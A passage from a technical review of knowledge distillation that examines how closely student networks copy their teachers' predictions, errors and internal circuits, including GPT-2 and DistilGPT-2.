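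Kang and Kim then trained networks without a teacher, using each network's own confusions as its soft targets, with the same target for every image in a class. After 200 passes through the data, this raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 75.86% to 76.85% and ResNet-50's from 78.48% to 78.63%. The number of feature clusters fell slightly, from 336 to 330, while the average number of images in which a feature appeared rose from about 2,724 to 3,021. They had seen the same kind of change in distilled students, but since it can occur without a teacher, it doesn't show that the students' features came from one.

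### Properties that depend on the teacher

Better evidence of transfer comes from giving a teacher an unusual property and checking whether only its own students acquire it. In *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, Ojha and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs with randomly altered colours, so that it learned to ignore colour changes. Its ResNet-18 student was trained only on photographs with normal colours. The researchers then measured how often each network classified a photograph and its recoloured copy the same way.

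The teacher did so 92.5% of the time and a label-trained student 71.3%. The distilled student reached 82.1%, about halfway between them. Agreement dropped considerably when Ojha and colleagues used a teacher that had not trained on altered colours. This control, which Kang and Kim's experiment lacks, shows that much of the improvement depended on what the original teacher had learned. Matching the teacher's middle layer, as in FitNets, was less effective here than matching its outputs, and matching deeper layers worked better.

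Students also inherited some of their teachers' weaknesses. Ojha and colleagues made small changes to images that caused a ResNet-50 teacher to misclassify them. These images fooled a label-trained ResNet-18 44.2% of the time and the teacher's students 48% to 52% of the time. In a similar experiment with another teacher, images designed to fool an unrelated network fooled distilled and label-trained networks about equally often, so distillation had not made the students easier to fool in general.

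Transfer was weaker between different kinds of architecture. When a transformer taught a convolutional network, the student's colour invariance improved less, and the images that fooled the teacher were no more likely to fool this student than to fool a student trained on labels.

These tests show that a student can acquire properties specific to its teacher, but they measure only behaviour. Two networks can both ignore colour while using different features to do so. In *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026) examined the internal activity of language models. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers and the teacher scores every token. Yu and colleagues trained a crosscoder on the student before distillation, the same student afterwards, and its teacher. A crosscoder describes the internal activity of several models with one shared list of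 features.

Two larger teachers had 42 and 30 features, respectively, that belonged mainly to them. Distillation passed none of these on to the student, whose average share of them was 0.19 both before and after training. It also created no new features that the crosscoder could detect. In all three teacher-student pairs, over 98% of the student's frequently used features had activation rates that changed by less than 20%.

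The larger changes often brought the student closer to its teacher. After distillation from a teacher of its own size, the student activated a feature for the word "Wait" 35% less often, and this feature was 34% less active in the teacher than in the original student. So the student learned to use its existing features more like the teacher did. Yu and colleagues' student was already a capable reasoning model that shared many features with its teachers, whereas an image classifier that starts from random weights has to build its features during distillation.

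## How closely the student copies the teacher

Researchers who look for shared features assume that the student has learned to answer as its teacher does. Distillation is meant to achieve this, but a student can become more accurate without copying its teacher closely. Fidelity is how closely the student's predictions match the teacher's, whether or not the predictions are right.

### Two measures and a control

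The simpler measure of fidelity is top-1 agreement, the share of test inputs on which both networks rank the same class first. The other is the average KL divergence, which takes in all the probabilities:

(1/n) Σₓ Σᵢ pᵢ(x) log [pᵢ(x) / qᵢ(x)]

Here pᵢ(x) is the teacher's probability for class i on input x, qᵢ(x) is the student's, and n is the number of inputs. The result is zero only if the two networks give identical probabilities on every input.

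Top-1 agreement and divergence can rank students differently. Suppose a teacher gives a picture 0.6 for dog and 0.4 for cat. A student that gives 0.99 for dog agrees with the teacher on the top class, but the divergence is 1.18. A student that gives 0.45 for dog disagrees on the top class, but the divergence is only 0.05. Yaşar (2026), in *Student Capacity Moderates Knowledge Distillation Effectiveness*, found that top-1 agreement was about the same for four pairs of ResNets on CIFAR-10, whether or not the student had gained accuracy. The divergence, however, showed that students trained to match their teachers' hidden layers ended up closer to the teachers' probabilities than students trained on the logits.

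Neither number means much alone, since two accurate networks agree most of the time even if neither copied the other. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of three unrelated networks with accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The first and third can agree on at most 60% of inputs, while the second and third must agree on at least 70%. The second agrees with the third more than the first does because it is right more often, not because it is a better copy.

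Distillation usually raises a student's accuracy, and that alone tends to raise its agreement with an accurate teacher. A student trained only on labels is therefore not a sufficient control. Stanton and colleagues also used a student distilled in the same way from a different teacher. If that student agrees with the first teacher about as often as the first teacher's own student does, the agreement comes from general competence rather than copying.

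### Digits and photographs

A student can copy its teacher almost perfectly on an easy task. Stanton and colleagues trained LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, on only 200 handwritten digits, which made it 84% to 86% accurate, and distilled it into a student with the same architecture. They used so few digits because a teacher trained on the full dataset would have been over 99% accurate, and any two networks that accurate agree on nearly every digit. With a transfer set of up to several hundred thousand images, the student agreed with the teacher on over 99% of test digits, so it must have reproduced more than nine in ten of the teacher's mistakes.

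The same method did much worse on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. When a ResNet-56 copied another ResNet-56, agreement on test images stayed below 80%, even after Stanton and colleagues added 50,000 synthetic images to the transfer set. When the teacher was an ensemble of five ResNet-56s, agreement reached 84.5% with ordinary flips and crops. The best augmentation method, which blends pairs of images, raised this only to 86%. Students trained to copy a different teacher often agreed with the ensemble nearly as much as its own students did.

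Agreement was similar on other datasets. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 student agreed with a single ResNet-50 teacher on 85.5% of test images and with an ensemble of five on 88.4%. For classifying film reviews as positive or negative, the figures were 86.5% and 90.8%. Stanton and colleagues suggest that averaging several networks smooths the scores of unlikely classes and makes them easier to match. The larger ensembles were also more accurate, which could account for some of the rise in agreement.

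The original labels can't have made these students differ from their teachers, because the main experiments trained on soft targets alone. Lack of capacity is also an unlikely cause, because students failed to match teachers with the same architecture. Roughly doubling the student's depth raised test agreement by 2 or 3 points at most.

### Why training stops short of a copy

Two explanations remain. The transfer set may contain too little information to distinguish a faithful student from an unfaithful one, or training may fail to make the student match the teacher even on that set.

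Stanton and colleagues tested the second explanation with ResNet-20s on CIFAR-100. They first replaced a type of layer that can make two networks with identical weights give different answers. This guaranteed that a perfect copy was possible, because the student could have had the teacher's weights. After 300 passes through the data, the student agreed with its teacher on 79% of its training images. After 5,000 passes, far more than usual, it agreed on 83%. Students trained with Adam, another common optimiser, did worse.

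They then started the student partway between random weights and the teacher's final weights:

θ_start = λ · θ_teacher + (1 − λ) · θ_random

With λ at 0.25 or below, training still settled on a poor match. At 0.375, agreement jumped to nearly 100%. The student could therefore represent the teacher's function, but training reached it only when the student started close to the teacher's trained weights. Starting from the weights the teacher had before training did not raise agreement.

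Ba and Caruana's distinction between what a network can represent and what it can learn also applies to distillation itself. They used soft targets to train networks to compute functions that training on labels had not found. Here, even training on soft targets fails to find a function that the student can certainly represent.

The ResNet-20 result doesn't explain every failure. With ordinary flips and crops, the larger ResNet-56 students matched their teachers almost perfectly on the training images but still disagreed with them on many test images. Training on more inputs helps determine the student's answers on other images, but it also makes the teacher harder to match during training. With 50,000 synthetic images, a ResNet-56 agreed with its ResNet-56 teacher on only 95% of the images it trained on. With rotations, vertical flips and colour changes combined, it agreed on about 60%. Yet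 students of the five-network ensemble agreed with the ensemble more on test images under this heavy augmentation than under some gentler methods that let them match it more closely in training.

### Students that beat their teachers

A perfect copy has the same accuracy as its teacher. If a born-again network, which is the same size as its teacher, is more accurate, it must therefore be an imperfect copy. If its accuracy is d percentage points higher, the two networks must disagree on at least d percent of inputs.

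Real students disagree with their teachers far more than the difference in accuracy requires. Stanton and colleagues' ImageNet student was 75.3% accurate and its single teacher 74.8%, so they needed to disagree on only 0.5% of images, but they disagreed on 14.5%. The film reviews have two classes, so exactly one network is right whenever the two disagree. The student was right on 80.4% of reviews and the teacher on 79.4%, and they disagreed on 13.5%. The student therefore corrected the teacher on about 7.3% of reviews and went wrong where the teacher was right on about 6.3%, so most of the disagreements cancelled out in its overall accuracy.

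A student that copies its teacher more closely can be a less accurate classifier. When Stanton and colleagues trained a ResNet-56 to copy another ResNet-56, enlarging the transfer set increased agreement between the two but lowered the student's accuracy towards the teacher's. With an ensemble of three networks as the teacher, agreement and accuracy both rose slightly, because the ensemble was much more accurate than any student and matching it helped more than departing from it.

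Even with better teachers, the most faithful student was not always the most accurate. Stanton and colleagues split the CIFAR-100 training images in half, trained teacher ensembles on one half, and distilled them into students using either half or both. Students trained on the teacher's half were more accurate but less faithful than students trained on the other half. Students trained on both halves were the most accurate and the most faithful.

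*On student-teacher deviations in distillation* (2023) compares the two networks' confidence on each input and reports that students usually exaggerate the teacher's high or low confidence. In all its image experiments, students often had even lower confidence on inputs where the teacher's confidence was low. In most of its language experiments, students had even higher confidence where the teacher's was high. This happened even when the two networks had the same architecture, so the student could have matched the teacher's probabilities.

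Lanzillotta and colleagues argue that fidelity matters more when data is scarce. Across several datasets and amounts of data, students that gained more agreement with their teachers also gained more accuracy, although agreement always stayed below 100%. They conclude that most of the benefit of distillation is associated with alignment to the teacher. But they measured both gains against students trained on labels, and a student that becomes much more accurate will usually agree more with an accurate teacher, whatever caused the improvement. A comparison with students trained by a different teacher would have shown how much of the correlation was due to copying.

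### Giving the teacher an unusual property

The experiments in *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* seem to point the other way. A student whose teacher ignored colour gave a photograph and its recoloured copy the same class 82.1% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a student trained on labels. But these figures measure how often a student's own answer stayed the same after recolouring, not how often it matched the teacher's.

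Even so, most of the gain depended on the teacher. When Ojha and colleagues distilled from an ordinary ResNet-50 that had not been trained on altered colours, the student reached 74.0%. So about 2.7 of the 10.8 points came with an ordinary teacher, and the other 8.1 came from what the colour-trained teacher had learned. Soft targets made from the labels and random noise, without a teacher, raised the score only marginally.

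Ojha and colleagues found a larger effect with shape. Image classifiers tend to rely on texture, so they often classify a picture with a cat's outline and an elephant's skin as an elephant. The teacher in this experiment had trained on pictures rendered in the styles of paintings, which made texture a poor guide. When it chose either the shape's class or the texture's class, it chose the shape's 81% of the time. A student trained on labels did so 21% of the time. The distilled student did so 26% of the time with a small weight on the teacher's targets and 50% with a large weight.

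The student with the large weight copied the teacher more closely but was less accurate on ordinary photographs than the other students. It scored 61.5%, close to the teacher's 60.2%, while the label-trained student scored 70.0% and the student with the small weight scored 70.7%.

Students also inherited their teacher's weaknesses without gaining accuracy, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed the transfer. Ojha and colleagues chose training settings that left students distilled from a ResNet-50 no more accurate than a student trained on labels. Images built to fool the ResNet-50 still fooled the distilled students more often than the label-trained one.

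Transfer from transformers to convolutional networks was again weak. None of a transformer's bias towards shape passed to its student. On a harder colour test, a colour-trained ResNet-50 raised its student's score from 60.8% to 75.3%, but a transformer teacher raised the same kind of student only to 62.5%. Ojha and colleagues attribute this to the different assumptions built into the two architectures, which current methods don't overcome.

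### When outputs determine the weights

It is odd that a student should learn how its teacher treats recoloured photographs when it never sees one. Ojha and colleagues offer a proof for the simplest case. As with the memorised data, a linear student that receives enough logits can solve for all of its teacher's weights. Their linear teacher also has a constant, b:

z = w · x + b

With m input numbers there are m + 1 unknowns, so the teacher's logits on m + 1 suitable inputs determine the student's answers on every input, including kinds it was not trained on.

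If a linear teacher takes two numbers, three inputs are enough to recover its two weights and its bias, b. For example, if its logits are 1 at (0, 0), 3 at (1, 0) and −1 at (0, 1), then b is 1, the first weight is 2 and the second is −2.

Ojha and colleagues require m + 1 linearly independent inputs, but a space of m dimensions can contain at most m. The proof works if the inputs become linearly independent once a 1 is added to the end of each to represent the constant. In the example, the three points must therefore not lie on one line. The same teacher gives a logit of 1 at (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), which do lie on one line, and a student with weights of 5 and −5 would match it at all three.

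Deep networks are harder to copy than linear ones. A CIFAR image consists of 3,072 numbers, so a linear teacher's outputs on 3,073 suitable images would determine it completely. CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images, but ResNet-56 students still disagreed with their ResNet-56 teachers on over a fifth of test images.

The proof fails for deep networks for two reasons. First, many different functions can match a deep teacher on the whole transfer set and differ elsewhere, so the equations no longer have one solution. Second, ordinary least squares can find a linear student's solution, but training a deep student requires searching a loss surface, and the ResNet-20s showed that this search can settle in the wrong place.

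Ojha and colleagues tested how closely a student copies its teacher. They trained a teacher on grey digits, coloured digits and digits pasted onto photographs, then distilled it into a student using only the grey ones. To compare two networks, they took planes through sets of three images and scored how similarly the networks divided each plane into classes. A score of 1 means the divisions were identical.

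| Images | Label-trained student | Distilled student |
|---|---|---|
| Grey digits | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Coloured digits | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| Digits on photographs | 0.47 | 0.59 |

The distilled student also classified 91.8% of coloured digits correctly, versus 72.9% for the student trained on labels. The teacher's answers on grey digits evidently constrained how the student would treat coloured ones, but did not come close to fully determining it.

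### Room for agreement to rise

Stanton and colleagues found that distillation hardly made students more like their own teachers, while Ojha and colleagues found that it did. The two groups mostly tested different inputs. Unrelated networks already agree on most ordinary test images, so distillation can increase agreement only a little there. They disagree much more on altered pictures such as sketches. Ojha and colleagues measured agreement on both. The last column below gives the share of the original disagreement that distillation removed. The teacher was VGG19, a convolutional network, and the student was ResNet-18.

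| Pictures | Agreement, label-trained | Agreement, distilled | Disagreement removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.6% | 77.2% | 7% |
| Sketches | 33.6% | 37.6% | 6% |
| Borrowed styles | 21.7% | 28.8% | 9% |
| Conflicting shape and texture | 22.8% | 29.3% | 8% |

Distillation raised the student's agreement with its teacher by two to four times as many percentage points on the altered pictures as on ordinary photographs, but the share of the disagreement it removed was small and fairly similar across them. On two further kinds of picture it removed 7% and 21%, though these figures come from only two students, whose results varied widely. When one transformer taught another, distillation removed 5% of the disagreement on ordinary photographs and 6% to 16% on the altered ones.

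The two papers do not really conflict. An unusual property, such as ignoring colour, is easy to detect in a student because other networks lack it. But even after distillation, teacher and student gave different answers for 62% of sketches. Agreement on ordinary test images is therefore a poor guide to agreement elsewhere, which matters to anyone who wants to audit a model through its student. These comparisons also did not include a student trained by a different teacher, so better general competence may explain some of the rise in agreement on altered pictures.

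### What the student inherits

The overall rate of agreement doesn't show which answers the student has copied. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2026), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, counted agreement separately on inputs the teacher got right and inputs it got wrong. They trained over 4,000 networks on images, sounds and text.

Two controls started from the same weights as the distilled student. One trained on the labels alone. The other trained on the usual mixture of hard labels and soft targets, but with a uniform distribution in place of the teacher's probabilities. This kept the form of the loss but removed all information from the teacher, and the resulting target is the same as in label smoothing.

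The table shows results for teachers and students with the same architecture. The agreement figures are for students trained with a weight of 0.9 on the teacher's targets, and the accuracy figures are for the best of three weights.

| Task | Agreement, labels | Agreement, distilled | Accuracy, distilled | Accuracy, uniform targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, teacher without strong augmentation | 84.7% | 84.9% | 60.5% | 60.7% |
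| Photographs, teacher with strong augmentation | 80.4% | 86.4% | 64.4% | 65.7% |
| Spoken commands | 85.6% | 88.6% | 88.7% | 89.2% |
| Shakespeare, one character at a time | 75.4% | 81.8% | 58.3% | 57.8% |

On the photographs and sounds, uniform targets improved accuracy at least as much as the teacher did, even where the student had clearly become more like its teacher, so copying and improving were again separate effects. Mason-Williams and colleagues conclude that distillation acts mainly as data-dependent regularisation and transfers knowledge only inconsistently.

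The conclusion is too general, because these experiments used a temperature of 1. The teacher in the first row classified 99.98% of its training images correctly, and its loss of 0.0014 corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.999 for the correct class. Such targets are almost hard labels, so they gave the student very little information beyond the labels themselves. Stanton and colleagues had seen the same problem with confident teachers. At a temperature of 1, the student of a three-network ensemble was no better than the student of a single network, but a temperature of 4 worked well.

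Uniform targets did not always work best. On ImageNet, a ResNet-18 taught by a ResNet-50 reached 70.3%, compared with 68.0% when trained on labels and 68.4% when trained on uniform targets.

More troublingly, distillation raised agreement with the teacher more on its errors than on its correct answers. With the strongly augmented teacher, agreement rose about 12 points over the best control on images the teacher got wrong, and much less on those it got right. On Shakespeare, it rose about 10 points on the teacher's errors and just over 2 on its correct answers. The gap grew with the weight on the teacher's targets and with the width of the student, so extra capacity mainly led the student to copy more mistakes.

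Mason-Williams and colleagues trace this to the gradient. With weight α on the teacher and a temperature of 1, the gradient on the logit of a wrong class k is

q_k − α · p_k

Training pushes the student's probability for a wrong class towards α times the teacher's, where α is the weight on the teacher's output and 1 − α is the weight on the correct label. Suppose there are two classes and the teacher gives 0.6 to the wrong one. With α at 0.9, the combined target is 0.54 for the wrong class and 0.46 for the right one, so a student that matches it repeats the teacher's mistake. With α at 0.5, the target is 0.3 for the wrong class and 0.7 for the right one, so a student that matches it chooses correctly.

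This explains why errors transfer, but not why they transfer more than correct answers do. Part of the difference must arise because agreement on errors had more room to rise, both on Shakespeare and on sketches. On Shakespeare, the teacher and the label-trained control were equally accurate, at about 57%, and disagreed on 24.6% of characters. Because the teacher alone was right about as often as the control alone was, each case can account for at most half of that disagreement. The control therefore already agreed with at least 79% of the teacher's correct answers and at most 71% of its errors. From these starting points, the gain in percentage points will be larger for errors even if distillation removes the same share of disagreement from both groups.

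There was also no comparison student trained from a different teacher. Some inputs mislead most networks in the same way, and such a student would show how many of the shared errors arise from those inputs. Mason-Williams and colleagues came closer to ruling out this explanation by planting an error that no ordinary teacher would make. They replaced "the" with "tha" throughout the copy of Shakespeare used to train one teacher, then counted how students completed words beginning with "th".

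| Model | "tha" | "the" |
|---|---|---|
| Altered teacher | 454 | 285 |
| Label-trained control | 106 | 665 |
| Distilled, teacher's weight 0.1 | 106 | 676 |
| Distilled, teacher's weight 0.5 | 199 | 583 |
| Distilled, teacher's weight 0.9 | 436 | 344 |
| Uniform targets, weight 0.9 | 127 | 826 |

The control's 106 probably come from words such as "that". The student picked up nearly the whole error when most of the weight was on the teacher, and none of it when that weight was 0.1. Ojha and colleagues found a less artificial case in a network that classified gender from photographs of faces. The teacher had trained on no faces from one racial group and did poorly on that group. The student's own training data would have made it roughly equally accurate across groups, but it improved less on that group than on the others.

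A student can inherit its teacher's errors without making more errors overall. In *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?*, Agarwal, Khare and Kumar (2026) distilled six teachers into five kinds of student that identify which jets (sprays of particles produced in a collider) come from top quarks. Distillation reduced the average KL divergence from the teacher by more than half. It also made every student accept more of the background jets that its teacher had wrongly accepted.

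These mistakes were largely the teacher's own. When two teachers disagreed about a background jet, a student was more likely to accept it if its own teacher had. The work on jets compares each teacher's students with those of other teachers, which the work on Shakespeare did not do.

Although the distilled students picked up some of the teacher's errors, they made fewer mistakes overall than students trained on labels, because the teacher wrongly accepts few background jets. At a threshold that lets through half of the true top-quark jets, the best teacher accepted one background jet in 644. A small transformer accepted one in 393 when trained on labels and one in 604 when distilled from that teacher. On the roughly 200,000 background jets in the test set, distillation cut its mistakes from about 510 to about 330.

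The exception was the 10% of top-quark jets on which the teacher was least confident. The teacher misclassified about half of these as background. A student trained on labels did better on them than the teacher, while distillation made the student more likely to repeat the teacher's mistakes.

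## Same behaviour, different internal circuits

Even a student that reproduced all of its teacher's answers, including the mistakes, might compute them differently. For example, one program can find the larger of two numbers by comparing them, and another by calculating (a + b + |a − b|)/2. The two programs give the same answer for every pair, so no list of answers would show which program produced it.

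The same problem arises inside any transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads that work in parallel. If two heads in a layer swap positions along with all their weights, the network computes exactly the same function, but a computation that was in head 3 is now in head 7. So if competence resides in particular components, we can't locate it by showing that a student's outputs match its teacher's, and students seldom match them fully anyway.

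### Two ways to add

Similar networks trained on the same task can arrive at different methods. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) examines small transformers trained to add numbers modulo p. Both methods in its title place each number a at an angle wa on a circle, where w is a whole-number multiple of 2π/p. The Clock method adds the two angles, as one adds hours on a clock. The Pizza method takes the midpoint between the two points on the circle. That midpoint lies at half the summed angle or directly opposite, and doubling its angle gives the sum either way. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) gives formulas for the logit of each candidate answer c, which for a single value of w are

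Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

Both are normally largest when c is correct. The extra factor in the Pizza formula is the midpoint's distance from the centre of the circle. With 12 hours and w = 30°, this factor is 0.87 for 8 + 6 but 0 for 8 + 2, because 8 and 2 are directly opposite each other on the clock. The networks use several values of w, so another value can supply the answer when the factor is 0 for one of them.

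Hard labels can't distinguish the two methods, since both give the right answers. Soft targets might, because the Pizza method's logits are smaller for some pairs of numbers. A student would then have to reproduce this pattern, but it could do so without copying its teacher's mechanism, for example by using the Clock method and rescaling the result.

Whether two networks share a mechanism also depends on how detailed the description is. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that Clock and Pizza networks carry out the same, more abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. A single network can also have several valid explanations. In the small networks tested in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), multiple circuits reproduced a network's behaviour with zero error, and several algorithms fitted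 its internal activity perfectly. Networks can also be described in terms other than circuits. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites work from the 1990s that modelled recurrent networks as machines stepping through a fixed set of states.

### How researchers locate a computation

An attention head moves information between tokens. At each position, it assigns a weight to every token it can read, collects information in proportion to those weights, and adds the result to a running total called the residual stream. The other main components, multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), add to the same total but process each position separately. The network computes its logits from the final total.

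Because this total is a sum, researchers can calculate how much each component added to a given logit. This method, called direct logit attribution, misses indirect effects, such as when a head matters only because a later head uses its output.

Activation patching tests whether a component helps cause a behaviour. Researchers run the network on two prompts that call for different answers, copy one component's activity from the first run into the second, and measure how far the output moves towards the first answer. In ablation, they replace a component's activity with an average and measure how much performance falls. To test a whole circuit, they corrupt everything outside it and check whether the behaviour remains. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of a model's performance.

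A standard test case is indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with Mary. Researchers subtract the logit for John from the logit for Mary and count the answer as correct if this logit difference is positive. Earlier work found a circuit of 26 attention heads for this task in the smallest version of GPT-2. Some detect that John appears twice, others steer attention away from John, and name-mover heads copy the remaining name to the output.

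### GPT-2 and its six-layer student

DistilGPT-2 is a student of that version of GPT-2. Its developer, Hugging Face, lists it at 82 million parameters and the teacher at 124 million. The teacher has 12 layers and the student six, and both have 12 attention heads in each layer.

*What Survives Distillation?* (Faumi and Sumanathilaka, 2026) compared the two models on indirect object identification and on a greater-than task. In the greater-than task, a model reads a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should continue with a number above 32.

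| Task | Measure | GPT-2 | DistilGPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Accuracy | 94.8% | 35.2% |
| Indirect object | Logit difference | 2.94 | −0.47 |
| Greater-than | Accuracy | 94.0% | 87.3% |
| Greater-than | Probability on valid years | 0.855 | 0.750 |

On the first task, the student scored below the 50% expected from guessing, so it systematically favoured the repeated name. Faumi and Sumanathilaka searched for student heads that had taken over the role of GPT-2's name-movers. Some heads' attention patterns correlated with a name-mover's at up to 0.78, but none attended more to the correct name than to the repeated one. No layer of the student added more than 0.017 to the logit difference, whereas GPT-2's layer 9 added 2.74.

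On the greater-than task, a comparison head in layer 9 of GPT-2 seemed to reappear in layer 4 of the distilled student. It was head 1 in both layers (counting from zero), and the two heads' attention patterns had an average correlation of 0.945. Faumi and Sumanathilaka conclude that distillation preserves circuits that fit within the student's depth and destroys those that don't.

The failure on names looks solid. *Distilled Circuits* (Haskins and Adams, 2025) also measured a clearly positive logit difference for the teacher (3.26) and a negative one for the student (−0.29). The exact scores depend on the prompts, though. GPT-2 scored only 79.7% in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) and 57% in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026).

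It is less certain that the greater-than circuit survives. An attention pattern shows where a head reads from but not what it does with the information, and Faumi and Sumanathilaka acknowledge that they did not verify the full circuit.

A general measure of similarity would not have revealed the student's failure. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) scores from 0 to 1 how similarly two networks' layers arrange the same inputs. It averaged 0.92 across layers at corresponding depths in these two models.

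### Depth, copied weights and distillation

The two models differ in their starting weights as well as their depth. Faumi and Sumanathilaka note that DistilGPT-2 began with every other layer of its teacher rather than with random weights. Li, El Mesbahi and colleagues (2021), in *A Short Study on Compressing Decoder-Based Language Models*, report that DistilBERT, a similar student, began with its teacher's layers 0, 2, 4, 7, 9 and 11. If Hugging Face used the same layer selection for DistilGPT-2, the student's layer 4 started as a copy of the teacher's layer 9, so head 1 in that layer started as a copy of the comparison head it now resembles.

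The head numbers support this. Since swapping heads within a layer leaves the outputs unchanged, a student that started from random weights would have no reason to put a function in the same numbered head as its teacher. Haskins and Adams matched seven heads in GPT-2 to heads with similar functions in DistilGPT-2. Four pairs fit the recipe exactly:

| Function | GPT-2 | DistilGPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
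| Detecting numbers | Layer 4, head 4 | Layer 2, head 4 |
| Attending to the previous token | Layer 4, head 11 | Layer 2, head 11 |
| Moving numbers to the last position | Layer 7, head 11 | Layer 3, head 11 |
| Finding the next number | Layer 9, head 1 | Layer 4, head 1 |

The other three matched less closely. Haskins and Adams also describe two components that the student dropped, a head in layer 1 and an MLP in layer 8. The recipe leaves out both layers, so these components may have been missing before distillation began.

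The recipe copies GPT-2's layers 9 and 11, which contain three of the five main name-movers. This also complicates Faumi and Sumanathilaka's account, which treats the name-movers as absent from the student because they are in GPT-2's upper layers. The student would have started with these three heads' weights but lost their function, perhaps because it lacked some of the heads that normally supply their information. Some of the patching may also have tested the wrong heads, because it matched student heads to the teacher's by layer and head number. For example, GPT-2's previous-token head in layer 4 would have moved to the student's layer 2, where Haskins and Adams found an almost identical head.

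Inheritance does not explain the positions of the two attention heads that Haskins and Adams matched in DistilBERT. Under the model's documented recipe for copying layers from its teacher, both heads would be elsewhere. Either training moved their functions or the matches are unreliable.

Neither comparison of GPT-2 with DistilGPT-2 included a six-layer model trained without the teacher's outputs, so we can't separate the effects of depth and distillation. Li and colleagues built such a model by cutting GPT-2 down to six layers and training it only on text. Its perplexity on Wikipedia articles was 45.19, compared with 45.26 for DistilGPT-2, but they did not examine its circuits. If it failed on names in the same way, the teacher's outputs would not be needed to explain the failure. A second control, trained from random weights, would show how much DistilGPT-2 depends on the copied layers.

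Tigges and colleagues tested Pythia models, which were trained without a teacher, on four tasks, including indirect object identification. Only Pythia-70m, which has six layers, tended to fall short. It is a poor match for DistilGPT-2, though, because it is narrower and learned from different text.

A model trained without a teacher can also score below chance. Dahiya and Blondin (2026) followed Pythia models through training in *Copying Before Suppression*. After 2,000 of 143,000 training steps, a model with 160 million parameters chose the correct name only 31.7% of the time, with a logit difference of −0.75. By the end of training, the difference was 3.79. Nine other training runs also dipped below chance.

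Dahiya and Blondin trace the dip to heads that copy the repeated name and develop before the model learns to suppress it. Replacing the copying heads' outputs with averages improved the logit difference. Transplanting the weights of a mature suppressing head into the early models produced 35% to 68% of the improvement that the rest of training would bring. DistilGPT-2 may have a similar imbalance. Faumi and Sumanathilaka suggest that it favours names that have appeared more often, but they did not test this.

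This task does not always require a circuit as deep as GPT-2's. Haskins and Adams measured a logit difference of 3.69 on it for the six-layer DistilBERT and 5.27 for its 12-layer teacher. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes a transformer with one layer and two heads that solves a symbolic version perfectly. Neither case proves that DistilGPT-2 could have succeeded, because DistilBERT can read text on both sides of a missing word and the symbolic version has no ordinary sentences.

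### Greater reliance on fewer components

In their main study, Haskins and Adams used prompts in which rising numbers appear among unrelated words, and the model has to give the next number. The logit difference was 6.11 for GPT-2 and 3.75 for DistilGPT-2. They then ablated the important heads one at a time. The table gives the share of the logit difference that each model lost, with the loss in logits in brackets.

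| Function of the ablated head | GPT-2 | DistilGPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting numbers | 33% (2.0) | 88% (3.3) |
| Moving numbers to the last position | 42% (2.5) | 73% (2.7) |
| Finding the next number | 35% (2.1) | 78% (2.9) |

Haskins and Adams conclude that the student relies more heavily on fewer components and lacks the teacher's backups. The percentages overstate this because the student's logit difference was smaller to begin with. Measured in logits, the student still lost more than the teacher in every row, but only slightly more for the head that moves numbers.

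They also think the student merged two of its teacher's MLPs. The MLP in the student's layer 4 resembled those in the teacher's layers 9 and 10, with similarities of 0.63 and 0.69. If the recipe copied layer 9 and left out layer 10, the resemblance to layer 10 may be a sign of real reorganisation, but it could also arise if the teacher's two MLPs were already alike. The student lacks the teacher's layer 8 MLP, which had pushed GPT-2 towards repeating the last number, so losing it probably helped.

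The heavier reliance on single components also appears in other pairs, including one with billions of parameters. The next table shows the average loss on the number task from ablating one component.

| Teacher and student | Teacher's loss | Student's loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 | 3.1% | 12.2% |
| BERT and DistilBERT | 6.3% | 16.9% |
| Llama 8B and Minitron 4B | 0.8% | 2.2% |

Each student has half as many layers as its teacher, so each component should matter about twice as much even if nothing else changed. The actual ratios are 4.0, 2.7 and 2.6, which leaves a smaller effect to explain. Minitron was also made by removing layers from Llama and then distilling, so its comparison lacks the same control as DistilGPT-2's. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* compares distilled students with undistilled controls and reports a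 related pattern, that the distilled students relied on a sparser set of interactions between parts of the input.

To compare circuits without inspecting every head, Haskins and Adams proposed an alignment score:

A = average of S · (1 − |I_T − I_S|)

The average is taken over matched pairs of components. S is the similarity of their activity, and I_T and I_S are their influence on the task in the teacher and the student, scaled so that the most influential component in each model gets 1. GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 scored 0.945 on the number task and 0.918 on indirect object identification, even though the student fails the second task. Pairs that hardly matter in either model differ little in influence, so they score well whenever their activity is similar. Enough of these pairs can keep the average high even when the few important components have stopped working.

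### Training the student to match chosen heads

If copying outputs doesn't reliably transfer a circuit, one can train the student to match the circuit directly. *Circuit Distillation* does this with a Llama teacher of 8 billion parameters and a student of 1 billion:

1. Find the attention heads that matter for a task in each model.
2. Ablate them one at a time, and pair each student head with the teacher head whose removal leaves the closest accuracy.
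3. Train the paired student heads on the teacher's answers, with an added penalty of 1 − CKA for each pair.

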